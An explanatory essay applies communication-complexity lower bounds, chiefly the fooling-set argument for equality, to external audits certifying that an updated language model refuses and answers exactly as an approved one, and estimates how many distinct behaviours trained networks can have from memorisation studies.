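# How much an auditor must see to certify that two models behave alike: the fooling-set bound and its limits

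## The audit question and the communication model

In an AI audit, someone outside the developing company checks whether an AI system meets a stated criterion. The criterion is often a comparison with another system. Suppose a regulator has approved a language model, and the developer updates it and says that the new version refuses and answers exactly as the approved one did. An auditor wants to confirm this, and the developer wants to reveal as little as possible about the new model. The audit question is how much information has to pass between them.

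Communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how many bits people must exchange to work out something that depends on data split between them. In their textbook *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak (2007) credit Yao with defining it. In their running example, two people each hold a string of n bits and want to know with certainty whether the strings are identical. They must exchange at least n bits, about as many as it takes one of them to read the whole string aloud. The simplest proof uses a fooling set, which is a collection of input pairs that share the same correct answer, chosen so that swapping the second strings between any two pairs gives at least one pair with the other answer. A list of a model's outputs is also a string, so the theorem would set a minimum on the information an audit requires if several assumptions about audits hold, some of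 which are doubtful.

Whether two models behave alike matters to regulators and companies. In the United States, AI labs have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). In the European Union, developers who sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must in some cases publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports. A model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" is exempt, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes a further exemption, from independent external evaluation, for a model that its developer can show to be similarly safe to one that already complied. That standard rests partly on comparable benchmark scores, so it is much looser than identical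 behaviour, but both use a model's similarity to another as a reason to inspect it less.

In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues ask what minimal access an audit needs. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the trained model, and find the trained model the least ambiguous basis for a verdict. A communication bound, if it applied, would express the minimum in bits rather than as a kind of access.

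### A million prompts

The developer and the auditor both know a fixed list of 1,000,000 prompts, and a model either answers or refuses each one. The model's behaviour is a string of 1,000,000 bits, in the order of the list, with 0 for an answer and 1 for a refusal. The approved model's string is the reference, and the developer claims that the updated model's string matches it in every position.

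The example is deliberately crude, which keeps the arithmetic simple. It ignores the wording of answers, so a careful reply to a chemistry question and a reckless one both score 0. There are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible behaviours, and any one of them fits in 125 kilobytes, less than many phone photographs. That much data is easy to send, so the floor matters, if at all, because of what the data contains. Here it is a complete map of what the model will and won't do on the list, and a developer may have good reason to keep such a map private. Cen and colleagues report that developers fear anything an auditor learns may leak to competitors, and they point out that enough queries would in theory let an auditor reconstruct a model outright.

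### The two-party model

The formal model has two parties, one holding a private input x and the other a private input y. Both know the function f they want to compute, and before seeing their inputs they agree on a protocol, a set of rules for who sends what and when. Starting with the party holding x, they take turns sending messages, each computed only from the sender's own input and the messages sent so far, until the last message gives f(x, y). The transcript is the full sequence of messages. A protocol is deterministic if its rules involve no random choices and the answer is right for every pair of inputs.

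*Infinite Communication Complexity and KW Games* (2026) treats a protocol as a tree. Each bit sent picks one of two branches, so a conversation follows a path from the root to a leaf that gives the verdict. A protocol is measured by the length of its longest path, which is the number of bits sent in the worst case over all inputs. In comparisons, the longest conversations are those in which the developer's claim is true. Two parties who read their strings to each other in blocks can stop at the first mismatch, but they must read to the end if the strings match.

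Some questions need little communication even when the inputs are long. Suppose the auditor only wanted to know whether the two models' refusals add up to an even number. Each side counts its own refusals and sends one bit, odd or even, and Arora and Barak show that these two bits suffice for inputs of any length. No function of two n-bit strings needs more than n + 1 bits, because one party can send its whole input and the other can reply with the verdict. According to *Infinite Communication Complexity and KW Games*, equality requires exactly n + 1 bits, which is 1,000,001 bits for the million prompts.

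### Three audit arrangements

The simplest way to fit an audit into this communication model is to give the auditor the reference, which is the regulator's record of the approved model's behaviour, and give the developer the updated model, which it runs privately. The two exchange messages until the auditor reaches a verdict. The transcript contains everything both parties send, while the disclosure contains only what the developer sends. The number of bits in the disclosure does not measure the value of the secrets it reveals.

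The developer usually knows the approved model as well, having built it, so it could compare the two models itself and send the auditor a certificate. In complexity theory, a certificate is a message from someone who knows both inputs, and each input's holder checks the message against their own input. In an audit, the auditor would check the certificate against the reference, and someone with access to the new model, perhaps an inspector on the developer's premises, would check it against that model. Without this second check, the certificate would show only that the developer knows the approved model. Arora and Barak count the bits in the certificate and any bits the checkers exchange afterwards, while *Recognizable Picture Languages* (2026) counts only the certificate, but the two measures are almost the same here.

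A short certificate can prove that two models disagree. If they differ on prompt 402,117, the developer names the prompt and the new model's decision on it, which takes 20 bits for the number and one for the decision. Agreement has no such short certificate, because one that worked for two different behaviours would also make both checkers accept a mismatched pair.

The two sides may also be barred from seeing each other's material. One custodian, say an escrow agent working for the regulator, holds the approved model and another holds the update. Each sends a single report to a referee, who announces whether the two models match. The custodians never talk to each other, so neither can use the other's report to shorten its own. This scheme can't take less communication than a conversation, because the first custodian could instead send its report to the second, who would then work out the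 referee's answer. Any lower bound for conversations therefore applies here too.

Which arrangement applies depends on the auditor's access. With black-box access, an auditor chooses prompts and sees only the outputs. An auditor who holds the reference and puts all 1,000,000 prompts to the new model receives 1,000,000 bits of disclosure, one per decision. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers set by training) and the internal activations. An auditor with the new model's weights and a copy of the reference has both inputs to the communication problem and needs no further communication, but handing over the weights discloses far more than 1,000,000 bits.

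### The disclosure argument

The argument that carries the theorem from strings to audits has six premises.

1. Certifying agreement means computing the equality function, which is 1 when two behaviours are identical and 0 otherwise. An auditor who would accept up to 1,000 changed decisions in the million, or who only cares that the refusal rate hasn't dropped, is computing some other function with its own price.

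2. Any of K behaviours is possible, for the approved model and the updated one alike. If nobody can rule out any pattern of refusals, K is 2 to the power of 1,000,000. If both sides already knew that each model was one of 1,024 archived versions with different behaviours, K would be 1,024.

3. The verdict must always be right, and chance may play no part in reaching it. This excludes spot checks on a random sample of prompts. It also excludes any method with a one-in-a-trillion rate of error, which most auditors would happily accept.

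4. The parties compute their messages honestly, from inputs fixed beforehand. In the formulation of *EFI Pairs Without One-Way Puzzles* (2026), a cryptography paper, the rules for every message are functions settled before the inputs arrive, and the parties simply follow them. A real developer could run a different model during the audit from the one it sells. *Trust from afar*, a study of remotely hosted models, starts from the fact that access through a provider's interface gives no way to verify which model is answering.

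5. The same model always gives the same outputs. Otherwise a model has no single behaviour to compare. The requirement is stricter than it sounds. Suppose a model departs from its usual decision once in a million prompts, at random and independently on each run. Two runs of that one model over the full list would then agree everywhere only about 14% of the time.

6. Computation is free. Only the bits sent count, and neither running the model on a million prompts nor analysing the results costs anything. The theory takes this to an extreme. Arora and Barak give a two-bit protocol for a problem in which one party has to decide whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which no computer can do in general.

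Given all six, the parties must exchange at least log₂ K bits. This follows from Arora and Barak's fooling-set lemma, which shows that a fooling set of M pairs requires at least log₂ M bits of communication. The K pairs in which both sides hold the same behaviour form a fooling set for equality. The lower bound is therefore 1,000,000 bits for the million prompts and 10 bits for the 1,024 archived versions. Both figures count the total bits sent in both directions, so they do not yet give a lower bound on what the developer alone discloses.

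The premises of honesty and free computation make the parties' task easier. If honest people with unlimited computers need a million bits, then a method that must also withstand a lying developer, or run on an ordinary budget, can't need fewer, provided the verdict still has to be right in every case. So the objections that developers may lie and that computation costs money do little to weaken the bound as long as certainty is required. Once an auditor accepts a verdict that is wrong only if somebody finds a very rare item in an astronomically large search space, limits on computation start to help the auditor. The argument does depend on treating agreement as equality, on the size of K, on the ban on chance and on repeatable outputs, and an actual audit may lack any of these.

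Applying the lemma about strings to audits is a proposal. The lemma itself is standard, but no published theorem shows that an audit satisfies its premises, and six searches of preprints and the wider web found no paper that applies fooling sets to audit disclosure.

### The nearest published results

Researchers mostly measure how demanding an audit is by counting queries to the model. One of their results loosely resembles the disclosure argument. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, discuss a 2022 scheme by Yan and Zhang for auditing statistical parity, the gap between the rates at which a model gives two groups a favourable decision. The scheme is meant to remain valid if the owner later changes the model, so it fixes the model's answers on a chosen set of inputs. The size of that set grows with the number of examples needed to reconstruct the model. Ajarra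 and Basu object that an owner who must keep all those answers can hardly change the model, and they look for audits that preserve only the fairness measure. Their objection would apply more strongly to an audit that required identical answers on every prompt.

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, come closest to a general theory. Their auditor checks a claimed average, such as the rate of harmful outputs, with help from a model owner whom the auditor doesn't trust. If g is the gap between the error the auditor tolerates and the error the auditor must catch, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g evaluations of the model and the owner needs on the order of 1/g². They prove matching lower bounds for both. For a gap of one percentage point, that means roughly 100 and 10,000 evaluations, up to constant factors. They drop the assumption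 of honesty but keep the half of the fourth premise that requires the model to stay fixed from before the audit begins. The bigger difference is that the auditor learns only an average, which shows very little about whether one model behaves like the other, because two models can refuse entirely different prompts and still have the same refusal rate.

Communication lower bounds have also been applied to AI alignment. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some artificial, about M tasks. Each task has an objective that assigns a score between 0 and 1 to every state of the world, and each agent starts with its own beliefs about which state is the true one. The agents exchange messages and update their beliefs. They succeed when, on every task, any two agents' expected scores differ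 by at most ε, with high probability. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs every protocol needs at least on the order of M N² log(1/ε) bits. With ten tasks, two agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 266 bits, times an unspecified constant. The proof counts message sequences one pair of agents at a time and does not use fooling sets. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) contains the full proof.

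Nayebi's agents are trying to reach agreement. They change their minds as they talk, none of them tries to deceive, and approximate agreement is enough. In an audit, the two behaviours are already fixed, and the auditor wants to know whether they match. The length of the behaviour determines the bound in the disclosure argument but doesn't appear in Nayebi's general bound, though a stronger bound for a narrower class of protocols includes a term for the number of possible states. Nayebi's general bound holds for both randomized and deterministic protocols, but the n-bit bound for equality no longer holds once the parties share random bits and tolerate an occasional error, because a fixed number of bits, set by the error they will accept, is then enough for strings of any length.

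## Why deterministic equality needs n bits, and which bits the proof counts

### The proof

Let the developer hold x, the updated model's string, and the auditor hold y, the reference string. Suppose a deterministic protocol for equality produces the same transcript on two different matching pairs, (x, x) and (x′, x′). Arora and Barak show that it must then give a wrong verdict on the mixed pair (x, x′), where the developer holds x and the auditor holds x′.

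On the mixed pair (x, x′), the developer speaks first and computes its message from x alone, so it sends what it would send on (x, x). The auditor, holding x′, would receive the same message on (x′, x′), because the two matching pairs share a transcript, so it sends the same reply as it would there. That reply is also the second message on (x, x), so the developer continues as it would on (x, x). At every later step, the speaker has the same string and has seen the same messages as in one of the two matching conversations, so it sends the next message of the shared transcript. The conversation therefore ends with the same last message, and the parties wrongly conclude that x and x′ are equal.

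A correct protocol must therefore have a different transcript for every matching pair. There are 2ⁿ matching pairs, one for each string of n bits. A protocol that never sends more than n − 1 bits has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ complete transcripts, because each bit at most doubles the number of possible transcripts. That is half the number needed, so a correct protocol must send at least n bits on some inputs.

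In the example with a million prompts, a scheme that always finished within 999,999 bits would produce the same transcript for two different behaviours when each is compared with itself. The two might differ only on prompt 402,117. If the approved model had one and the update had the other, the auditor would pass the update. The argument doesn't depend on what the messages contain, so neither compressing the strings nor letting each question depend on the last answer avoids the bound.

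### Three prompts

With three prompts, there are eight possible behaviours and 64 possible pairs. In the table below, each row is a string the developer might hold, each column is a string the auditor might hold, and each entry is the correct verdict.

| | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **000** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **001** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
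| **010** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **011** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **100** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **101** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **110** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **111** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A bit from the developer depends only on its own string and the conversation so far, so it divides the remaining rows into two groups. A bit from the auditor likewise divides the remaining columns. The pairs that fit the conversation so far therefore always form a rectangle, which is a set of rows crossed with a set of columns, not necessarily adjacent. When the conversation ends, every pair in the remaining rectangle gets the same verdict, so in a correct protocol each final rectangle must contain only 1s or only 0s.

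Suppose the parties exchange only two bits, each sending the first bit of its string. This cuts the table into four blocks of sixteen cells. The top left block holds four 1s and twelve 0s, so the parties can't yet give a verdict there. No other choice of two bits would work either, because two bits leave at most four rectangles for eight 1s. At least one rectangle must then contain two 1s, say those at (010, 010) and (110, 110). That rectangle includes row 010 and column 110, so it also includes the cell where they cross, which holds a 0.

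Three bits give eight rectangles, one for each 1 on the diagonal. But a rectangle that contains a 1 can't also contain a 0, so the 56 zeros need at least one more rectangle, which takes a fourth bit. Four bits are enough, because the developer can send its three-bit string and the auditor can reply with a one-bit verdict. This protocol produces sixteen rectangles, which are the eight diagonal cells and the eight rows with their diagonal cells removed.

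### Where the extra bit comes from

The same count works for strings of any length n ≥ 1. The diagonal takes 2ⁿ rectangles and the zeros take at least one more, but n bits can produce only 2ⁿ rectangles, so equality needs exactly n + 1 bits. The Communication Complexity Group Project's *CommunicationComplexity.Functions.Equality* proves this in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step of a proof. It also proves that no bits are needed when n is 0 and both parties hold the empty string.

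The extra bit is there because both sides have to learn the verdict. Braverman makes that part of the definition in *Communication and information complexity* (2022). Yao, who introduced the model in *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing* (1979), counts differently. In his example, two people each have a number and want to know whether the sum is even. He counts one bit, because once one person has said "odd" or "even", the other knows the answer. Arora and Barak count two bits for essentially the same problem.

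In an audit, often only the auditor needs to know whether the strings match. The developer then sends its string and the auditor compares it with its own without replying, which takes exactly n bits. Fewer bits can't suffice, because on the mixed pair the auditor holds x′ and sees the shared transcript, just as it would on (x′, x′), and so reaches the same verdict. For the million prompts, this convention lowers the figure from 1,000,001 bits to 1,000,000. The difference doesn't matter in practice, but it explains why sources disagree by one.

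### The general lemma

The same argument works for any yes-or-no comparison. If two members (x, y) and (x′, y′) of a fooling set with answer b produced the same transcript, then by the induction above, the swapped pairs (x, y′) and (x′, y) would also produce it. The protocol would then answer b on all four pairs, but at least one of the swapped pairs has the other answer. Each member therefore needs its own transcript, so a protocol for a comparison with a fooling set of M members needs at least log₂ M bits, rounded up. The Communication Complexity Group Project's *CommunicationComplexity.Deterministic.Rectangle* also contains a Lean proof of this general form. Applied to K matching pairs, the bound gives the log₂ K bits in the disclosure argument, but it does not determine how large K is for a trained network.

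The lemma requires only one of the two swaps to fail, which extends the bound beyond exact equality. A regulator might allow the update to be stricter than the approved model and require only that it refuse every prompt the approved model refused. The matching pairs meet this standard because both models in a pair refuse the same prompts. Any two different behaviours disagree on some prompt, which one refuses and the other answers. The swap that gives the refusing behaviour to the approved model and the answering behaviour to the update fails the standard. The 2ⁿ matching pairs therefore form a fooling set here too, and checking the one-sided standard also takes at least n bits.

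This standard holds when the update answers none of the prompts that the approved model refuses. Checking it means deciding whether two sets of prompts overlap, which is the well-studied disjointness problem. Bun (2019), in *Fooling Sets, Rank, and Covers*, proves the n-bit bound for disjointness with a fooling set that pairs each set with its complement. In the audit, these are the matching pairs.

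### Certificates of sameness and of difference

Duris (2016), in *Some notes on two lower bound methods for communication complexity*, credits the fooling-set method to Yao's 1979 paper and a 1981 paper by Lipton and Sedgewick on computer chip design. Mehlhorn and Schmidt (1982) write in *Las Vegas is better than Determinism in VLSI and Distributed Computing* that Yao determined how much communication a few specific functions require, including the identity function, which is another name for equality. They credit Lipton and Sedgewick with noticing that lower-bound arguments of this type also hold for nondeterministic computation, in which the parties may guess and need only be able to confirm a correct guess. A certificate supplied by someone else can take the place of the guess, so the bound also applies to certificates.

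Under Bun's definition, some certificate must convince the checkers if the claim is true, and none may convince them if it is false. Suppose the developer writes the certificate, the auditor checks it against the reference, and an inspector on the developer's premises checks it against the new model. If the same certificate worked for two different behaviours x and x′, an inspector holding x and an auditor holding x′ would both accept it, and a false claim would pass. So each of the 2ⁿ possible behaviours needs its own certificate, and identifying one takes n bits. The checkers may also need to tell each other what they found. According to *A note on exact external information complexity* (Wunderlich, 2026), counting those messages adds at most two bits, so the total for the million prompts is between 1,000,000 and 1,000,002 bits.

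A certificate that two models behave alike therefore encodes their full behaviour. Each certificate the checkers would accept belongs to exactly one string, so anyone who knows the scheme can work out the string from the certificate.

Certifying a difference takes far fewer bits. The 21-bit certificate names a prompt and the new model's decision, so there are 2,000,000 possible certificates, two for each prompt. Bun leaves out the decision and lets the checkers exchange two bits instead. *A note on the nondeterministic communication complexity of equality* (Hoyrup, 2026) gives the exact minimum number of certificates, which comes from a different kind of code.

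With three prompts, there are eight possible behaviours. The letters A to E form ten pairs, so each behaviour can have its own pair. If the two models differ, their pairs differ, so the new model's pair contains a letter that the reference's pair lacks. That letter is the certificate. The inspector confirms that it is in the new model's pair, and the auditor confirms that it isn't in the reference's. This scheme uses five certificates, while naming a prompt and a decision would use six. Four letters would be too few because they form only six pairs. For a million prompts, Hoyrup's formula gives 1,000,011 certificates instead of 2,000,000. Naming one of them takes 20 bits, and the checkers don't need to communicate with each other.

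Fooling sets give too weak a bound to show that a certificate of difference needs 20 bits, so the proof uses certificates of sameness. Hoyrup notes that the largest fooling set for difference has three members, such as the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1), so the lemma gives only two bits however long the strings are. Suppose k certificates are enough to expose every possible difference. Someone could then prove that two strings match by recording, with one bit per certificate, which of the two checkers would reject it. Those k bits form a certificate of sameness, which needs n bits, so k is at least n. Naming one of n certificates takes log₂ n bits, or 20 for a million prompts.

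Bun's second condition protects the auditor from a dishonest certificate writer. Whatever the developer puts in the certificate, a false claim of agreement fails. This protection depends on honest checkers who hold the true strings. If the developer gave an inspector a different model, the inspector would be checking the wrong one.

Two other methods give the same bound for equality. The rectangle method counts how many single-verdict rectangles a partition of the table requires. Arora and Barak show that the number of bits required is at least the logarithm of this count and at most sixteen times the square of that logarithm. The rank method, from Mehlhorn and Schmidt, treats the table as a matrix. A rectangle of 1s surrounded by 0s has rank one, so a matrix of rank r needs at least r rectangles, and the table for equality, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, has the full rank of 2ⁿ.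 Rectangle counting is the strongest of the three methods, while rank and fooling sets each do better than the other on some functions. Duris cites functions for which rank gives the full n bits and fooling sets give no more than log₂(10n), about 23 bits when n is a million, and others for which fooling sets give n bits and rank gives about 0.79n. The fooling set has a practical advantage for audits because, as Mehlhorn and Schmidt stress, the rank method applies only to deterministic conversations. For example, the table for "different" also has full rank, yet 20 bits are enough to certify a difference among a million prompts.

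### Who sends the bits

The theorem sets a lower bound on the total number of bits the two sides send, and its proof doesn't depend on which side sends them. For example, an auditor can send the entire 1,000,000-bit reference to the developer, who compares it with the new model and answers yes or no. The conversation takes 1,000,001 bits, but the developer discloses only the one-bit answer.

Intermediate splits also work. The developer can send its decisions on the first k prompts while the auditor sends the reference's decisions on the rest. The auditor checks the first part, and the developer checks the second and reports the result. The total is still n + 1 bits, and the developer discloses k + 1 of them.

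Restricting who may send messages brings the developer's share of the communication back up. If only the developer may send them, it needs a different message for every behaviour, which takes n bits. If x and x′ produced the same message, an auditor holding x couldn't tell a match from a mismatch. The arrangement with two custodians and a referee requires the most communication. If the update's custodian sent the same report for x and x′, and the approved model's string were x, the referee would receive the same pair of reports whether the models agreed or not. The same argument applies to the other custodian, so each must send n bits.

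| Arrangement, for 1,000,000 prompts | Bits from the developer's side | Bits from the auditor's side |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sends its string and the auditor compares | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| The auditor sends the reference and the developer answers | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Each sends half, and the developer reports on its half | 500,001 | 500,000 |
| Two custodians report separately to a referee | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
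| An honest developer already knows the reference | 1 | 0 |

The last row is a serious problem for the disclosure argument. The lower bound assumes that each string is known to only one party, but a developer that built the approved model knows both. If it is honest, it can compare them alone and send a single bit meaning "equal", though that bit only repeats the claim the auditor set out to check. The bound applies again when the auditor no longer trusts the developer and asks for a certificate, but then the developer sends a million bits describing the reference, which the auditor already has.

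An inspector can avoid even that by taking a copy of the reference onto the developer's premises and comparing it with the new model there. A million bits then go in and one comes out. So the theorem on its own sets no useful minimum on how much information leaves the premises. It sets one only with an added rule, for example that the reference may not travel or that the auditor may not send anything.

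### What the bits reveal

The number of bits sent also doesn't measure how much the auditor learns from them. An auditor who holds the reference and learns that the new model matches it can look up all of the new model's decisions in its own copy. No protocol can prevent this, because the verdict alone gives the auditor this information.

How much the auditor learns from a verdict depends on what it believed beforehand. In information theory, an event of probability p conveys log₂(1/p) bits. With three prompts and no idea how the new model behaves, the auditor gives "equal" a chance of one in eight, so that verdict conveys 3 bits, enough to specify the entire string. "Different" has a chance of seven in eight and conveys 0.19 bits, because it rules out only one of the eight possible strings. The average gain is 0.54 bits. A real auditor would start with different odds. If developers who claim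 that nothing has changed are right nine times out of ten, and the auditor knows it, "equal" conveys only 0.15 bits, because the developer's claim already conveyed most of the information.

Braverman (2011), in *Interactive information complexity*, uses this idea to define the information cost of a protocol as the sum of what each party learns, on average, about the other's string from the transcript. The average depends on how likely each pair of strings is, so Braverman uses the worst-case distribution over pairs. For equality, the cost stays below a fixed constant however long the strings are, even if the verdict must always be right.

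The protocol behind this result compares parities, meaning whether a model refuses an odd or an even number of the prompts in a subset. The parties publicly draw a random list of n subsets, chosen so that no two different strings have the same n parities. In each round the developer tells the auditor its model's parity on the next subset, and the auditor compares it with the reference. They stop at the first mismatch, with the verdict "different". If all n parities agree, the strings are certain to be equal.

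Suppose the new model's string is 010, the approved model's is 110, and the first subset contains prompts 2 and 3. Both strings have one refusal there, so the parities agree. The second subset contains prompts 1 and 3, where the new model refuses neither and the approved model refuses one, so the parities differ and the audit ends. Whenever two strings differ, each round has at least a one-half chance of exposing the difference, so the developer reveals fewer than two parities on average. When the strings match, all n rounds take place, but the auditor could have predicted every answer from the approved model's string, which it already has. Braverman calculates that each party learns less than 4.5 bits.

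The protocol is no shorter than sending the whole string. Braverman points out that an error-free protocol for equality needs a number of bits proportional to n even if it uses randomness. The advantage is privacy, mainly for developers whose claims turn out to be wrong. A developer that sends its string gives the auditor a complete record of the new model's refusals even if the update fails the audit, whereas this protocol would reveal only a parity or two. This privacy depends on the auditor following the rules. An auditor who hid a mismatch and let the rounds continue would collect all n parities and could calculate the entire string from them.

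Wunderlich proves that an outsider who sees the transcript but has no copy of the reference learns, on average, at least log₂(1/ρ) bits from any protocol that is always right. Here ρ is the probability of the most likely rectangle with a single verdict. The bound also holds when the parties toss coins in private to choose their messages. Suppose the outsider is sure that the models match but considers every behaviour equally likely. No rectangle with a single verdict contains more than one matching pair, so ρ is 2⁻ⁿ and the outsider learns all n bits. If the developer and the auditor are also sure that the models match, they learn nothing from each other, because each already knows that the other's string is the same as its own. A competitor who records a million-bit conversation can therefore learn the entire behaviour from it even when the auditor learns nothing. Parties who shared a secret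 key could encrypt the conversation, but the communication model doesn't give them one.

The low information cost of equality doesn't extend to the one-sided standard, under which the update must refuse whatever the approved model refused. Braverman proves that the information cost of disjointness grows in proportion to n, even if the verdict need only be slightly more reliable than a coin toss. Random parities don't help because they detect any difference between two strings and can't distinguish a new refusal, which the standard allows, from a new answer, which it forbids. The parties can still choose which of them learns more. If the auditor sends the reference, the developer learns all of it and discloses one bit. But in the worst case at least one of them must learn a great deal about the other's string. In this respect, the one-sided standard is harder to check than equality, although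 it sounds more lenient.

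## How large n is for a learned model

The n-bit bound assumes that either model could produce any of the 2ⁿ patterns of answers and refusals. A trained network may be able to produce only K of them, in which case the bound is log₂ K bits.

No stronger bound exists, because a simple protocol achieves this one. Before the audit, the developer and the auditor agree on a numbering of the K behaviours. The developer then sends the number of the new model's behaviour, which takes log₂ K bits rounded up, and the auditor looks it up and compares. This protocol relies on the sixth premise, which puts no limit on computation. In practice, nobody could write out such a numbering for a real network, and even checking whether two networks agree on every input is a hard computation.

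### Behaviours and weight files

K counts behaviours, so two weight files that give the same outputs on the agreed list count once. A network with P parameters of b bits each has 2^(bP) possible weight files, and each file produces one behaviour, so K is at most 2^(bP). *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) also uses bP as the number of bits needed to represent a model. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes.

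However large the network, a list of a million prompts with yes-or-no answers allows at most 2 to the power of 1,000,000 behaviours. The trillion-parameter model in the running example therefore has, on average, at least 2 to the power of 15,999,999,000,000 weight files for each behaviour. If the behaviour included the full text of each answer, at 500 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit would rise to about 2 to the power of 8.3 billion, and specifying one behaviour would take up to about 8.3 billion bits, or 1 gigabyte.

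Baldi and Vershynin (2019), in *The capacity of feedforward neural networks*, define the capacity of a network design as the binary logarithm of the number of functions it can compute, which equals log₂ K when the list contains every possible input. Their simplest case is a single threshold neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 1,048,576 possible input combinations, so the neuron's behaviour is a string slightly longer than the one in the running example. But its capacity is only between 190 and 400 bits, even if the weights have unlimited precision. Two parties who each held such a neuron could therefore compare them with 400 bits instead of a million. The size of the weight file is a poor measure of capacity here too, because 20 weights and a threshold at 64 bits each take 1,344 bits, most of which make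 no difference to the outputs.

For larger networks of threshold neurons, Baldi and Vershynin prove an upper limit that grows faster than the number of weights. If every layer has 4,096 neurons, the limit is 4,096 bits per connection. A network with 16-bit weights stores at most 16 bits per connection, so for wide networks the size of the weight file is the tighter limit.

### Symmetries

Some of the duplication among weight files is easy to count. Reordering the hidden units in a layer, which are the neurons between a network's input and output, doesn't change the function the network computes if their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) puts this redundancy at d!, the number of possible orders, for a layer of d units. For 4,096 units, log₂(4,096!) is about 43,000 bits. One 4,096 by 4,096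 weight matrix at 16 bits per weight has about 268 million bits, so accounting for reordering reduces the bit count by about 0.016%.

Networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive totals unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, have another symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. There are infinitely many such factors in principle, but a 16-bit weight has at most 65,536 values, so rescaling accounts for at most 16 bits per unit, or 65,536 bits for the layer. Both symmetries together remove about 0.04% of the bits in that one matrix.

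K could still be far below 2^(bP). *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes hidden symmetries of ReLU networks that neither reordering nor rescaling explains. Duplicates also arise when a unit outputs zero on every prompt in the list. Its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the network's outputs on those prompts, so in a layer of this size, each inactive unit adds another 65,536 bits that have no effect. The survey also cites conditions under which two ReLU networks that agree on part of the input space must be the same up to reordering and rescaling, but those conditions don't hold for every network. Subtracting the known symmetries therefore gives only a slightly better upper limit on K.

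### Counting behaviours through memorisation

A lower limit on the number of possible behaviours has to come from what networks can learn. Suppose a training procedure accepts any of 2^C data sets, and someone can always recover the data set from the trained model's outputs. Different data sets must then lead to different behaviours, so there are at least 2^C behaviours.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained transformers on random facts of the form "the capital of France is Paris". The largest test had 16,640 entities and three relations, which gave 49,920 questions, each with a randomly chosen entity as its answer. There are about 2 to the power of 700,000 such data sets, and the smallest model that learned every answer had about 321,000 parameters. If that model could learn any of the data sets, log₂ K on those questions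 would be at least 700,000. At 16 bits per parameter, log₂ K can be at most about 5.1 million.

A few training runs can't show that every data set is learnable, but the estimate barely depends on whether every one is. If only one data set in a thousand were learnable, the estimate would fall by ten bits. The researchers drew the answers at random, so if learnable data sets were much rarer than that, their training runs would probably have failed.

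Their main finding is that the width of the network needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The total number of parameters still grows with the data, as the limit of 2^(bP) requires, because the embedding table holds one row of parameters for each entity. In the largest test, this table contains 99% of the parameters. At the six largest sizes, the networks stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, counting all parameters, and the figure was levelling off.

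In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) also measured partial memorisation. They trained small models on sequences of 64 random tokens and used each model's predictions to compress its own training data. Random data have no patterns, so any saving must come from information the model stored. As they enlarged the data set, the saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits for 16-bit training and 3.83 for 32-bit training, so most of the extra 16 bits per parameter did not store any data.

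A saving of C bits also sets a minimum for K, because anyone who has the model's predictions and the compressed file can rebuild the data. If the data take D bits and the compressed file takes D − C, there are 2^D possible data sets but only 2^(D−C) possible files. Data sets that share a file must therefore correspond to different model behaviours. If the saving is the same for every data set, there must be at least 2^C behaviours.

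Other tasks give lower figures. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), transformers that had to memorise random labels stored about 0.78 bits per parameter.

### A trillion parameters

The table applies these figures to a model with a trillion parameters.

| Basis of the count | Bits per parameter | log₂ K for a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Every bit of a 16-bit weight file (upper limit) | 16 | 2,000 GB |
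| Random token sequences, Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 450 GB |
| Random facts, Basareh and colleagues | 2.04–2.19 | 255–274 GB |
| Random labels, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 98 GB |

Only the top row is a proven limit. The other rows multiply a per-parameter average from small models by a trillion parameters. Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models with at most 20 million parameters, so the 450 GB figure assumes the same rate holds for a model 50,000 times larger. A proof would also need the average saving over all possible data sets, but the researchers trained on five random draws for each size.

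The measurements may well be too low. Gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't always find the best weights, so Morris and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on capacity. How much a model stores also depends on how much it is trained. Basareh and colleagues cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which transformers stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times and only 1 bit after seeing it 100 times.

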